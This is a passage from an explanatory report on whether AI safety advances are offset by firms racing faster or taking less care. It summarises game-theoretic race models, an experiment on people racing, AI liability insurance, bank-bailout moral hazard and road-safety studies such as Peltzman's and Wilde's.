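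Rivalry makes this race far more dangerous, but the safety advance would backfire even without it. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3, and the chance of a disaster would be 22 percent before the safety advance and 39 percent after it. The backfire does require that the advance improve safety at every level of capability, a condition Modeling Cooperation thought restrictive, and that capability have no upper limit.

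Lower risk can also lead firms to release systems earlier. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either release a system now or test it first. A firm that releases early can withdraw the system if it proves unsafe, but only after the harm is done. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps the larger share of the market.

Suppose two firms must each choose between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it first. Tests take one period and catch every fault, and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. An unsafe system would cost a firm nine times what a safe one would earn it in the first period. Later profits count for five times as much as early ones, and the first firm to release keeps 70 percent of the market. If the chance that the systems are unsafe is 30 percent, both firms wait for the tests, and nobody is harmed.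 If a safety advance lowers that chance to 15 percent, each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. The chance of a disaster rises from zero to 15 percent, and both firms earn less than if both had waited.

Better testing makes waiting more valuable, but Choi and colleagues find that it can either increase or reduce premature release. When a firm learns more from its own tests than it could from watching a rival's release, the rival's release makes the firm more eager to release too. They call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

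### Lower hazard and faster safety research

In *Racing to Ruin*, nobody makes the technology safer while the firms advance, so a firm can't wait for safety research to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add that possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development between zero and one, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g < 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

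Pacing here means that both firms advance at speed g and stay exactly on the threshold, while racing means that both advance at full speed. A firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate of α, and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of β. If both advance at full speed, profits grow at α − β. If both pace, they grow at g(α − β). Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, at the price of the hazard. In the simplest case, where the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, joint pacing pays both firms at least as much as joint racing when

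hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, with time in years. The cutoff is then 0.10, so at a hazard of 0.12 both firms earn more by pacing. If a safety advance cuts the hazard to 0.08, they earn more by racing. If a different advance then raises g to 0.7, the cutoff falls to 0.06 and they earn more by pacing again. A safety advance therefore favours racing when it lowers the danger of running ahead of safety research, but favours pacing when it speeds up that research.

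This calculation only compares payoffs. The firms' choices also depend on what each expects of the other, because two firms that would both earn more by pacing may still race if neither trusts the other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Below the cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and firms that start level on the threshold can't sustain pacing. Above it, pacing is also an equilibrium, and racing remains one until the hazard exceeds a second, higher cutoff of (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth at that rate, and its rival's progress hurts it either way, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger.

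The table gives both cutoffs when α is 0.4 and β is 0.2.

| Hazard | Speed of safety progress (g) | Pacing possible from | Racing possible up to | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Pacing and racing |
| 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Racing |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.12 | Pacing and racing |
| 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.06 | Pacing |

Raising g to 0.7 makes pacing possible again, but doesn't guarantee that firms already racing will go back to it.

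The effect of cutting the hazard from 0.12 to 0.08 depends on whether the firms were already racing. If they were, they continue to race, and the chance of a disaster within five years falls from 45 to 33 percent, which is the full benefit of the safety advance. If they were pacing, the advance leads them to start racing, which raises the chance from zero to 33 percent.

Better containment of models that nobody fully understands would mainly lower the hazard. A research programme that keeps extending the range of systems people know how to make safe would raise g, the speed at which the threshold rises. A single breakthrough might instead raise the threshold once without changing g, and racing firms would then be safe only until they overtook it again. With g at 0.5 and the threshold one unit ahead of them, they would catch up in two years.

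The case for faster safety research also weakens if the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises gradually with distance above it. Racing firms then stay close to a fast-moving threshold and face little danger, so they have less reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with such a hazard, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to the firms' top speed.

Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. AI companies keep their newest models internal for a time, so a firm could speed up in secret and build a lead before its rival responded. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate hazards, pacing can last only if this delay is no longer than a certain maximum. With the numbers in the first row of the table and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, their formula gives a maximum of 1.1 years. The maximum would be 3.1 years at a hazard of 0.15 and zero at 0.10.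 A safety advance can therefore make pacing more fragile well before the hazard reaches the cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. An evaluation that reveals the capabilities of a company's unreleased models could therefore help preserve restraint, even though a reassuring safety evaluation might reduce it.

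Greater visibility can also discourage cooperation, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that at moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make cooperation harder, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

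### How much of the race comes from the contest

Developers in these models race because each wants to beat the others and because each ignores part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize.

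Safety knowledge builds up over time, so each month of delay usually lowers the total hazard. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab will accept another month. A lab that arrives a month later loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, 0.25 percent because it values later profits less and 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. But when a lab speeds up, it counts only its own third of the loss it imposes on the industry, so the required reduction is three times as large, at about 8.3 percent. A common rule that set the same research share for all three labs would lower the required reduction to 0.25 percent, because it would change nobody's chance of the prize and would account for the whole loss.

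| Situation | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race but count the full danger of their own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule. Removing competition first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the two cases. Removing it after the labs have begun to count the full danger of their research closes only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because competition and the labs' failure to count the full danger multiply each other's effects. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

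The result also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan uses 25 percent instead, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and ignored danger becomes the larger cause. Gan also sets the strength of the contest by assuming that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, not by measuring actual competition. The contest's large share at the higher risk partly reflects that assumption.

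The same model can estimate how much safety research achieves when nothing limits speed. In the baseline, each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety. If every lab had to use 25 percent, racing labs would raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all they would have left, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on research, the same share for safety would reduce it to 4 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

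Gan also varies how much knowledge safety research produces, which gives an offset directly. If it produced 25 percent more, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent with the labs' behaviour unchanged. But the labs respond by raising their share of capability research to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, an offset of 26 percent. With 50 percent more knowledge, the offset is 34 percent. When safety research becomes twice as productive, the labs reach the 95 percent limit on capability research, and the offset falls to 29 percent because the performance boundary that Modeling Cooperation described begins to restrict their response.

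The most specific estimate from these models is an offset of a quarter to a third of the safety gain, but it comes from an invented scenario. Labs in the model choose one research share for the whole takeoff and can't react to one another. The estimate does suggest that competition can leave most of a safety gain intact when labs are already moving fast. A lab that spends half its computing power on research can at most double that share, whereas a lab held to the common rule could increase its share more than a thousandfold.

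Gan's results for a single cautious lab support the same conclusion. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is only 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. It follows that if a safety advance led the cautious lab to rejoin the race, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 18 percentage points. If it led all three labs to abandon a common rule, the chance would rise by 69 points. A safety advance could therefore do much more damage by undermining a common rule than by undermining one lab's restraint.

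Competition need not have this effect. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases are far from meeting this condition, because they come after a delay, leave some research private and also reach foreign competitors.

### The number of developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. The paper finds that when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and less into safety. This makes development faster and raises the risk of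 doom if a firm succeeds.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build artificial general intelligence even though each expects to be worse off once it arrives. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Extra resources always speed up development, but they can also lower the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put some of the resources into safety. Above that number, extra resources raise the risk. A technique that lets firms achieve the same safety with less effort frees up resources too, so it might well do more good in an industry with few firms, although it also makes safety work itself more effective.

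In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own computing power as others join, so the total grows. With two labs, each spends 11 percent of its computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, each spends 50 percent, and the chance is 75 percent. With four or five, each spends 95 percent, the maximum, and the chance is 81 percent. More competition therefore raises the risk, but it also leaves labs less room to respond to a safety advance by speeding up, and at the maximum they have none. A large offset is more likely in an industry of two or three labs that are still below that limit.

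The two models differ on whether one company's caution spreads. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to moving more slowly should cause its competitors to slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's baseline, competitors don't react to a small slowdown, and they would speed up if the prize were a little smaller relative to the rest of a company's value. If caution does spread, a leading company that relaxes after a safety advance will probably cause others to relax too, including some that gained nothing from the advance.

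### A race between people

All of these models assume that developers know the risk and respond to it sensibly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 people.

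In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. They earned 2 or 2.4 points, compared with 0.6 or 1 for safe moves, depending on what the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

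Unsafe moves raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. A player who made only unsafe moves faced the maximum risk, and one who made them half the time faced half that risk. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs and kept everything else the same.

In their main preregistered comparison, the researchers found no significant difference in how often people chose unsafe development between the group with a maximum of 60 percent and the group with a maximum of 90 percent. The higher maximum should have mattered a great deal, because it reduced what two players who always chose unsafe development could expect from about 27 points each to about 7. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, also didn't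 predict their choices.

The other player's last move was a much better predictor. In the fullest analysis, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round by about 80 percent, for players who were level and had just played safe. Falling behind seems to have mattered too. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because it was only just statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers left out each player's first-round move. A lead also did not lower the odds for players who had just made an unsafe move.

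If developers behaved like these players, who took the same risks whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60 or 90 percent, a safety advance would keep most of its benefit. A safeguard that lowered the maximum from 90 to 60 percent would cut setbacks by a third. An advance would be dangerous if it encouraged even one company to speed up, because its rivals would tend to follow whether or not their own systems had become safer.

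There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, seems to have chosen unsafe development more often, though the difference was not significant in their analysis of later rounds. The most common rate of unsafe play was also lower in the group with a maximum risk of 90 percent. So people may respond to large differences in risk and overlook smaller ones. The findings about rivals came from exploratory analysis after the registered predictions had failed. They show only associations, because each player's moves depended on everything that had happened before.

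The experiment also differed from AI development in that each player risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could ruin competitors and the public too. No player saw the risk fall during the game, as it would after a safety advance. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would have taken without one.

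## Moral hazard when others bear the loss from AI failures

Players in that experiment could lose only their own winnings. An AI developer can pass much of a loss on to an insurer, to taxpayers, or to victims who never receive full compensation, and the more it can pass on, the less it gains from preventing the loss. A safety advance can worsen this problem even if nobody overestimates its benefits, because it may lead outsiders to accept more of the risk.

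### Why cover can weaken care

Suppose a firm sells an AI agent that makes payments for its customers. Each year the agent has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $50 million, for which the firm is liable. Having staff review the agent's riskiest actions would cut that chance to 1 percent and cost $200,000 a year. The review would save $500,000 a year in expected losses, so the firm pays for it.

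An insurer then offers to cover the whole loss. Assuming the review will continue, it charges $500,000 a year (ignoring its own costs and profit). But the firm no longer gains anything from the review, and the insurer can't see whether it happens. The firm stops paying for it, the chance of an accident returns to 2 percent, and the insurer has to raise the premium to $1 million. The firm is worse off too, since the review and the cheaper premium together would have cost it only $700,000. It would promise to keep the review if the insurer could check.

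Insurers can leave part of the loss with the firm, check what it does, or charge it according to its risk. In this example, a deductible, the part of a loss that the firm pays itself, must exceed $20 million before the review is worth paying for, so it removes much of the firm's cover. Trout (2025), who examines insurance for frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that even small deductibles can change behaviour more than this calculation implies. A risk-based premium would be $500,000 with the review and $1 million without it. This restores the firm's full incentive to do the review, but the insurer has to monitor the firm to know which price to charge.

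| Arrangement | What the review saves the firm each year | Chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No insurance | $500,000 | 1% |
| Full cover at a flat price | $0 | 2% |
| Cover with a $10 million deductible | $100,000 | 2% |
| Cover with a $30 million deductible | $300,000 | 1% |
| Full cover at a risk-based price | $500,000 | 1% |
| No insurance, firm worth only $15 million | $150,000 | 2% |
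| Compulsory full cover at a risk-based price, same small firm | $500,000 | 1% |

The firm worth $15 million is what lawyers call judgment-proof, because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Bankruptcy limits its loss and leaves the rest to its victims. This works like free insurance, so the firm would not choose to buy real insurance. If the law makes it buy full cover, it pays for the rest of the loss through the premium. Trout cites studies of environmental damage in which firms that could escape through bankruptcy took less care, and compulsory insurance reduced the problem. Insurance can therefore make a firm more or less careful, depending on how much of the loss the firm faced before and how well the insurer can observe the firm's behavior.

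### How a safety advance can move the loss to others

Suppose a new safeguard cuts the agent's accident rate by 40 percent, whether or not the firm keeps its review. With the review, the chance of an accident falls from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The review now prevents fewer accidents, but it still saves $300,000 a year, so a firm that bears the whole loss keeps it, and its accident rate falls by the full 40 percent.

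If the safeguard reassures an insurer and it offers full cover at a flat price, the firm drops the review. The chance of an accident is then 1.2 percent, higher than before the safeguard existed, and the offset is 150 percent.

A certificate can do the same. Passing an audit might limit a developer's liability, either by law or because a court accepts it as evidence of reasonable care. If the safeguard earned the firm a certificate that halved its liability, the review would save the firm only $150,000, and the firm would stop doing it. Neither change alone would have this effect, because the review saves $300,000 with the safeguard and full liability, and $250,000 with half the liability and no safeguard.

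An evaluation may make insurance available where there was none, because insurers avoid risks they can't measure. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes too fast for insurers to base prices on past accidents, and that they should use performance tests and simulated attacks instead. The group, which includes people from insurers, universities and AI companies, wants more cover so that businesses will be confident enough to use AI agents. It cites surveys in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and over 90 percent wanted insurance for it.

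That fear restrains use, and insurance would remove some of that restraint. This could be worthwhile, but any estimate of how insurance affects the number of accidents has to include the growth in use. If an insurer's conditions cut accidents per use by a third and insurance leads to 50 percent more use, the number of accidents stays the same.

Crowding out can happen without insurance, because outsiders take over the cost of a precaution rather than the loss. If outside researchers gave the firm a free safeguard that cut accidents by 70 percent, the firm's $200,000 review would save only $150,000 in expected losses, and even a fully liable firm would drop it. The chance of an accident would then be 0.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent, an offset of 43 percent. This isn't obviously a bad result, because the firm saves more on the review than it adds to the expected loss, but it becomes a problem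 when someone else bears that loss.

Finally, more of the economy may adopt AI as it becomes safer, and a government will find it harder to let a company fail if hospitals and banks depend on its models. Each safety advance could then increase the expectation of a rescue. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI.

### Evidence from banking

Governments have insured deposits and rescued failing banks for decades, so researchers can compare banks with more and less protection. Deposit insurance helps prevent panics, but customers who can't lose their money have little reason to leave a risky bank. In *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (2002), Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak and banks could set interest rates freely.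 The effect was stronger when the insurance covered more and when the government ran it. The causal link is somewhat uncertain, because governments with fragile banks may have been more willing to insure them.

The effect of deposit insurance on bank risk also depends on the period studied. Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu (2013), in *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?*, studied 4,109 listed banks in 96 countries. From 2004 to 2006, more generous insurance was associated with riskier banks and a more fragile financial system, though good supervision reduced the harm to the system. During the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the kind of period the insurance is mainly meant for, banks in countries with deposit insurance were less risky than others.

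*Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) is the best source for the size of the effect. It uses records of every bailout and distressed exit among German banks from 1995 to 2006. Because banks in trouble are the ones that get bailouts, a simple correlation between bailouts and risk would not show that expecting a rescue leads banks to take more risk. Dam and Koetter therefore first estimated each bank's chance of rescue if it got into trouble, using regional political factors that affect bailouts but shouldn't affect how a bank lends. They then tested whether banks more likely to be rescued got into trouble more often. When the expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, the probability of distress rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

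That is an increase of about 42 percent. If AI developers reacted as strongly, a safety advance that cut failures by 30 percent and raised the expectation of rescue by two standard deviations would achieve almost nothing, since 0.7 × 1.42 is about 1. If the advance halved failures, the reaction would offset about 42 percent of the gain. But two standard deviations is a large change, and one safety advance would probably move expectations much less.

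A weakness of the estimate is that Dam and Koetter counted a bank as distressed if the authorities rescued it or pushed it into a merger, so a region with generous authorities might record more distress even if its banks were no riskier. They had to assume that the authorities rescued only banks that would otherwise have failed. In an earlier version, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (2011), they also tried measures of risk that don't depend on rescues. For instance, banks with better prospects of rescue had more bad loans, but their core capital was no lower.

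The earlier version, which covers 3,517 banks and reports a slightly larger effect, also tests whether supervisors can reduce the moral hazard. When they acted against a bank's managers, for example by blocking an appointment, weaker moral hazard lowered the probability of distress by an average of 0.62 percentage points. Fines lowered it by 0.45 points in the same way, though less reliably. Warnings, which supervisors used more often, had no detectable effect on moral hazard. With other measures of risk, the result for managers disappeared, while the result for fines mostly held. The average probability of distress was 8 percent, so strong supervision helped but left most of the risk of distress in place.

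German savings banks provide a test of removing protection, because they lost their government guarantees in 2001. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) followed them from 1996 to 2006 in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, a working paper which concludes that losing the guarantees caused the banks to take less risk. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of countries, since the change resulted from a lawsuit.

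In theory, protection from loss can also encourage care. *Bailouts and systemic insurance* (2014) considers a bank that might fail because other banks fail. Such a bank benefits less from lending carefully, because it may fail anyway. A promise of rescue increases that benefit, which can outweigh the moral hazard if contagion is likely and the rescue leaves the bank's owners with little profit. AI developers whose fortunes depend on one another might react similarly to protection against a rival's accident, though no such protection is possible against a catastrophe that kills everyone.

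### Would a government rescue an AI developer?

Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting public help "charity hazard." He thinks it requires that an accident could be large enough to force the government to act, and that the industry be too important to abandon. He considers the first condition met until someone can rule out the catastrophes experts warn about. He considers the second increasingly likely as American administrations of both parties come to treat AI as vital to the economy and national security.

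Besides bailing a company out, the government might contain the damage, compensate victims, or give the company favourable loans and contracts afterwards. Trout found little sign of such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, although the companies responsible did rely on the government's emergency response. A disaster might also turn the public against AI and bring severe regulation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did for American nuclear power. A developer that expects such a backlash has more reason to be careful.

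In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. But refusing to protect a company from lawsuits is easier than refusing to help it when it is about to collapse. In Dam and Koetter's model of banks, a regulator can't credibly announce in advance whom it will rescue, because it will save a bank that is too big to fail whatever it said before. A workable plan for letting an AI developer fail while its customers keep their service may therefore change the developer's expectations more than statements like Bessent's.

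### When insurance can make developers more careful

AI insurance for everyday accidents now somewhat resembles the flat-price row of the table. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents is covered by cyber and liability policies that don't mention AI, so insurers don't charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, which removes both the moral hazard and the cover.

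Catastrophes are different, because existing policies almost always exclude causes such as nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Insurance can't be causing much moral hazard where it doesn't pay. Trout's 2025 analysis asks whether compulsory insurance for catastrophes would make frontier developers more careful than they are without it. (He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the analysis.)

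His case rests mainly on the race for market share, safety research that benefits rivals who didn't pay for it, and founders who are too optimistic about rare disasters. Bankruptcy is less central because he puts the most that one company can insure commercially at about $20 billion, which Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay themselves. Developers also share a reputation, so one company's accident could ruin the business of all of them. An insurer would charge the company every year for the risk of a disaster that it might otherwise ignore.

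Nuclear power is Trout's main precedent. American plant owners now have a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which requires them to belong to an industry safety institute. The institute inspects the plants, and its findings affect their premiums. Trout finds that mutuals and specialised insurers generally control moral hazard best, because they know the industry and gain directly from fewer accidents. But the owners created this system only after the Three Mile Island accident. By then they already had liability insurance from a specialised insurer, and since 1975 the law had required them to share the cost of a major accident at any plant above that coverage. They would have paid their share only after an accident, and the obligation did not lead them to police one another.

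Trout contrasts two ways of making insurance compulsory for AI. The weaker one would require many firms to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait to learn the right price from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through a captive, an insurer they own, so the requirement would have no effect on them.

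The version he prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and could not use a captive insurer. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but he expects few offers much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers didn't.

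One objection is that nobody knows how to price these risks. Trout thinks that insurers handle a danger reasonably well once they have recognised it, even with poor data, but that dangers they haven't thought of can ruin them, as terrorism nearly did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He accepts that premiums might depend on crude measures, such as a company's size and the sectors it serves, and might reflect little of how careful it is.

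Even crudely priced insurance would limit some risk compensation. If a developer responded to a safety advance by serving twice as many customers, its premium would rise even if the insurer understood nothing about its models. But the premium wouldn't rise if the developer quietly cut its testing. To catch that, the insurer would have to inspect the company or require particular precautions as a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with two-step logins.

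The insurer also has no financial reason to reduce losses above its coverage limit. If the limit is $2 billion, it gains nothing from a measure that keeps a $5 billion disaster from becoming a $500 billion one. Trout argues that above some level of damage, companies and insurers probably wouldn't put much more effort into prevention anyway, and that work to prevent insurable catastrophes should also make uninsurable ones less likely. The second argument is plausible for failures with the same cause, but it applies much less to dangers that appear only in more capable systems.

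Trout thinks insurance works better under strict liability than under a negligence rule. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, which courts often judge by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covers the whole industry could therefore keep claims down by keeping safety standards low, and might even resist a new safety technique that would raise those standards. Strict liability removes that motive because the company pays however careful it was.

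### Liability protection in exchange for certification

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they met a safety standard. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI systems, and its original version gave certified developers a defence against some claims for injury and damage. Trout doubts that such a bill is needed for small and medium accidents, because customers want insurance and quality checks for AI products and companies already sell them.

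Suppose that, besides the staff review, the payments firm can spend $100,000 a year looking for new faults, which cuts its remaining chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. This saves $150,000 in expected losses, so a firm that bears the full loss does both. Now suppose a certificate requires only the review and removes all liability. The firm keeps the review but stops looking for new faults, and its chance of an accident returns to 1 percent.

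Without the certificate, the firm worth $15 million takes neither precaution and has a 2 percent chance of an accident. Freedom from liability is worth $300,000 a year to the firm, so it pays $200,000 for the review, and the chance of an accident falls to 1 percent. The certificate therefore makes this careless firm safer, although it makes a careful firm more dangerous.

If the certificate instead only capped liability at $40 million, the larger firm would keep looking for new faults because doing so would still save it $120,000. But the small firm would have no reason to seek the certificate, because bankruptcy already limits its loss to less than the cap. Compulsory certification or insurance would cover the small firm without limiting anyone's liability.

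Supporters of protection can fairly say that it draws companies into a system of checks they might otherwise avoid. Clear rules also help insurers, who are reluctant to set prices or invest in prevention when they can't predict what courts will decide. The case for protection is weakest when the technology is changing quickly, because a standard can list only known precautions and a certificate earned by one model may be a poor guide to the next. If several bodies offer certificates, developers can also choose the least demanding, which fits Redwood Research's more general argument that companies under outside pressure look for the cheapest way to satisfy it.

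By the autumn of 2026, policymakers in Washington had made several proposals to increase AI companies' liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that holding AI companies liable was the best way to guarantee safety, and he rejected exemptions for them (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A House Democrat also proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

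*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on, which combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. If any of those laws let victims sue, and the new federal duty gave them no equivalent right, developers could face less liability than before, even though the bill contained no exemption for them.

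## How much drivers, athletes and patients offset safety gains

A bank or an AI company can pass much of a loss on to other people, but drivers, cyclists and patients bear most of their own losses. If they take more risk when something becomes safer, the reason is therefore mostly risk compensation rather than moral hazard. Researchers have measured their reactions since the 1970s, and estimates of how much of the safety gain they offset range from about zero to about 100 percent.

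The argument is older than the measurements. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes a claim from the late 1930s that better brakes will not in themselves make a car safer to drive, because the driver soon learns that the car can stop sooner and leaves less room in front, so the safety margin stays proportionally the same.

### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

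In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit safety features that, according to Econlib, included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such features, so they should have cut deaths by about 17 percent.

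In 1975, Sam Peltzman tested whether drivers offset the gains from car safety rules. He measured how the death rate had moved with income, drinking, speed, the share of young drivers and other factors before the rules, then used those relationships to predict how many people would have died in later years without them. If the safety features worked as engineers expected, actual deaths should have been about 17 percent below the prediction. Peltzman found almost no gap, which is an offset of nearly 100 percent. His most confident conclusion, which Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that safety regulation had not affected the highway death rate.

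Peltzman argued that drivers had used the extra protection to drive faster and less carefully. Fewer car occupants died than he predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. If he was right, part of the drivers' gain came with more harm to people outside the car. His separate monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more cautious and calls the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

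Peltzman's result depends heavily on his prediction. A 17 percent error in it would make a complete success look like a complete failure. The roads were also already getting safer for other reasons. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, put the average fall in the US fatality rate at 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010. Joksch's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) reconstructed the equations and found them too unstable to predict anything. Some of Peltzman's explanatory factors were correlated with each other, and some important ones were missing. His comparisons across states and across years also gave different estimates of how much the main factors mattered.

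Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman had grouped deaths. When Robertson distinguished deaths involving cars from those involving motorcycles and removed some misleading proxy measures, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths among car occupants without harming pedestrians. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits were much larger.

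Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Strong, and said that if an undergraduate submitted it, he would ask for a redo. He added that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. The 1975 figure is weak evidence for a full offset, but the later studies don't rule out a partial one.

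### Wilde's target level of risk

In 1982 the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. His theory of risk homeostasis holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. They set the target by weighing the gains and losses of risky behaviour, such as saved time and speeding tickets, against those of safe behaviour, such as insurance discounts and uncomfortable belts. If a safety device doesn't change those gains and losses, the theory predicts that people will eventually offset 100 percent of its benefit, so only a change in incentives can make them safer for long.

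Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Insurance claims fell by 40 percent, then returned to normal over six weeks. Road deaths also fell and took about two years to return to their earlier level. Drivers presumably took more care while the roads felt strange. A 1994 simulator experiment partly supported him. Higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster without having more accidents, while a higher cost of crashing greatly reduced accidents without changing their speed.

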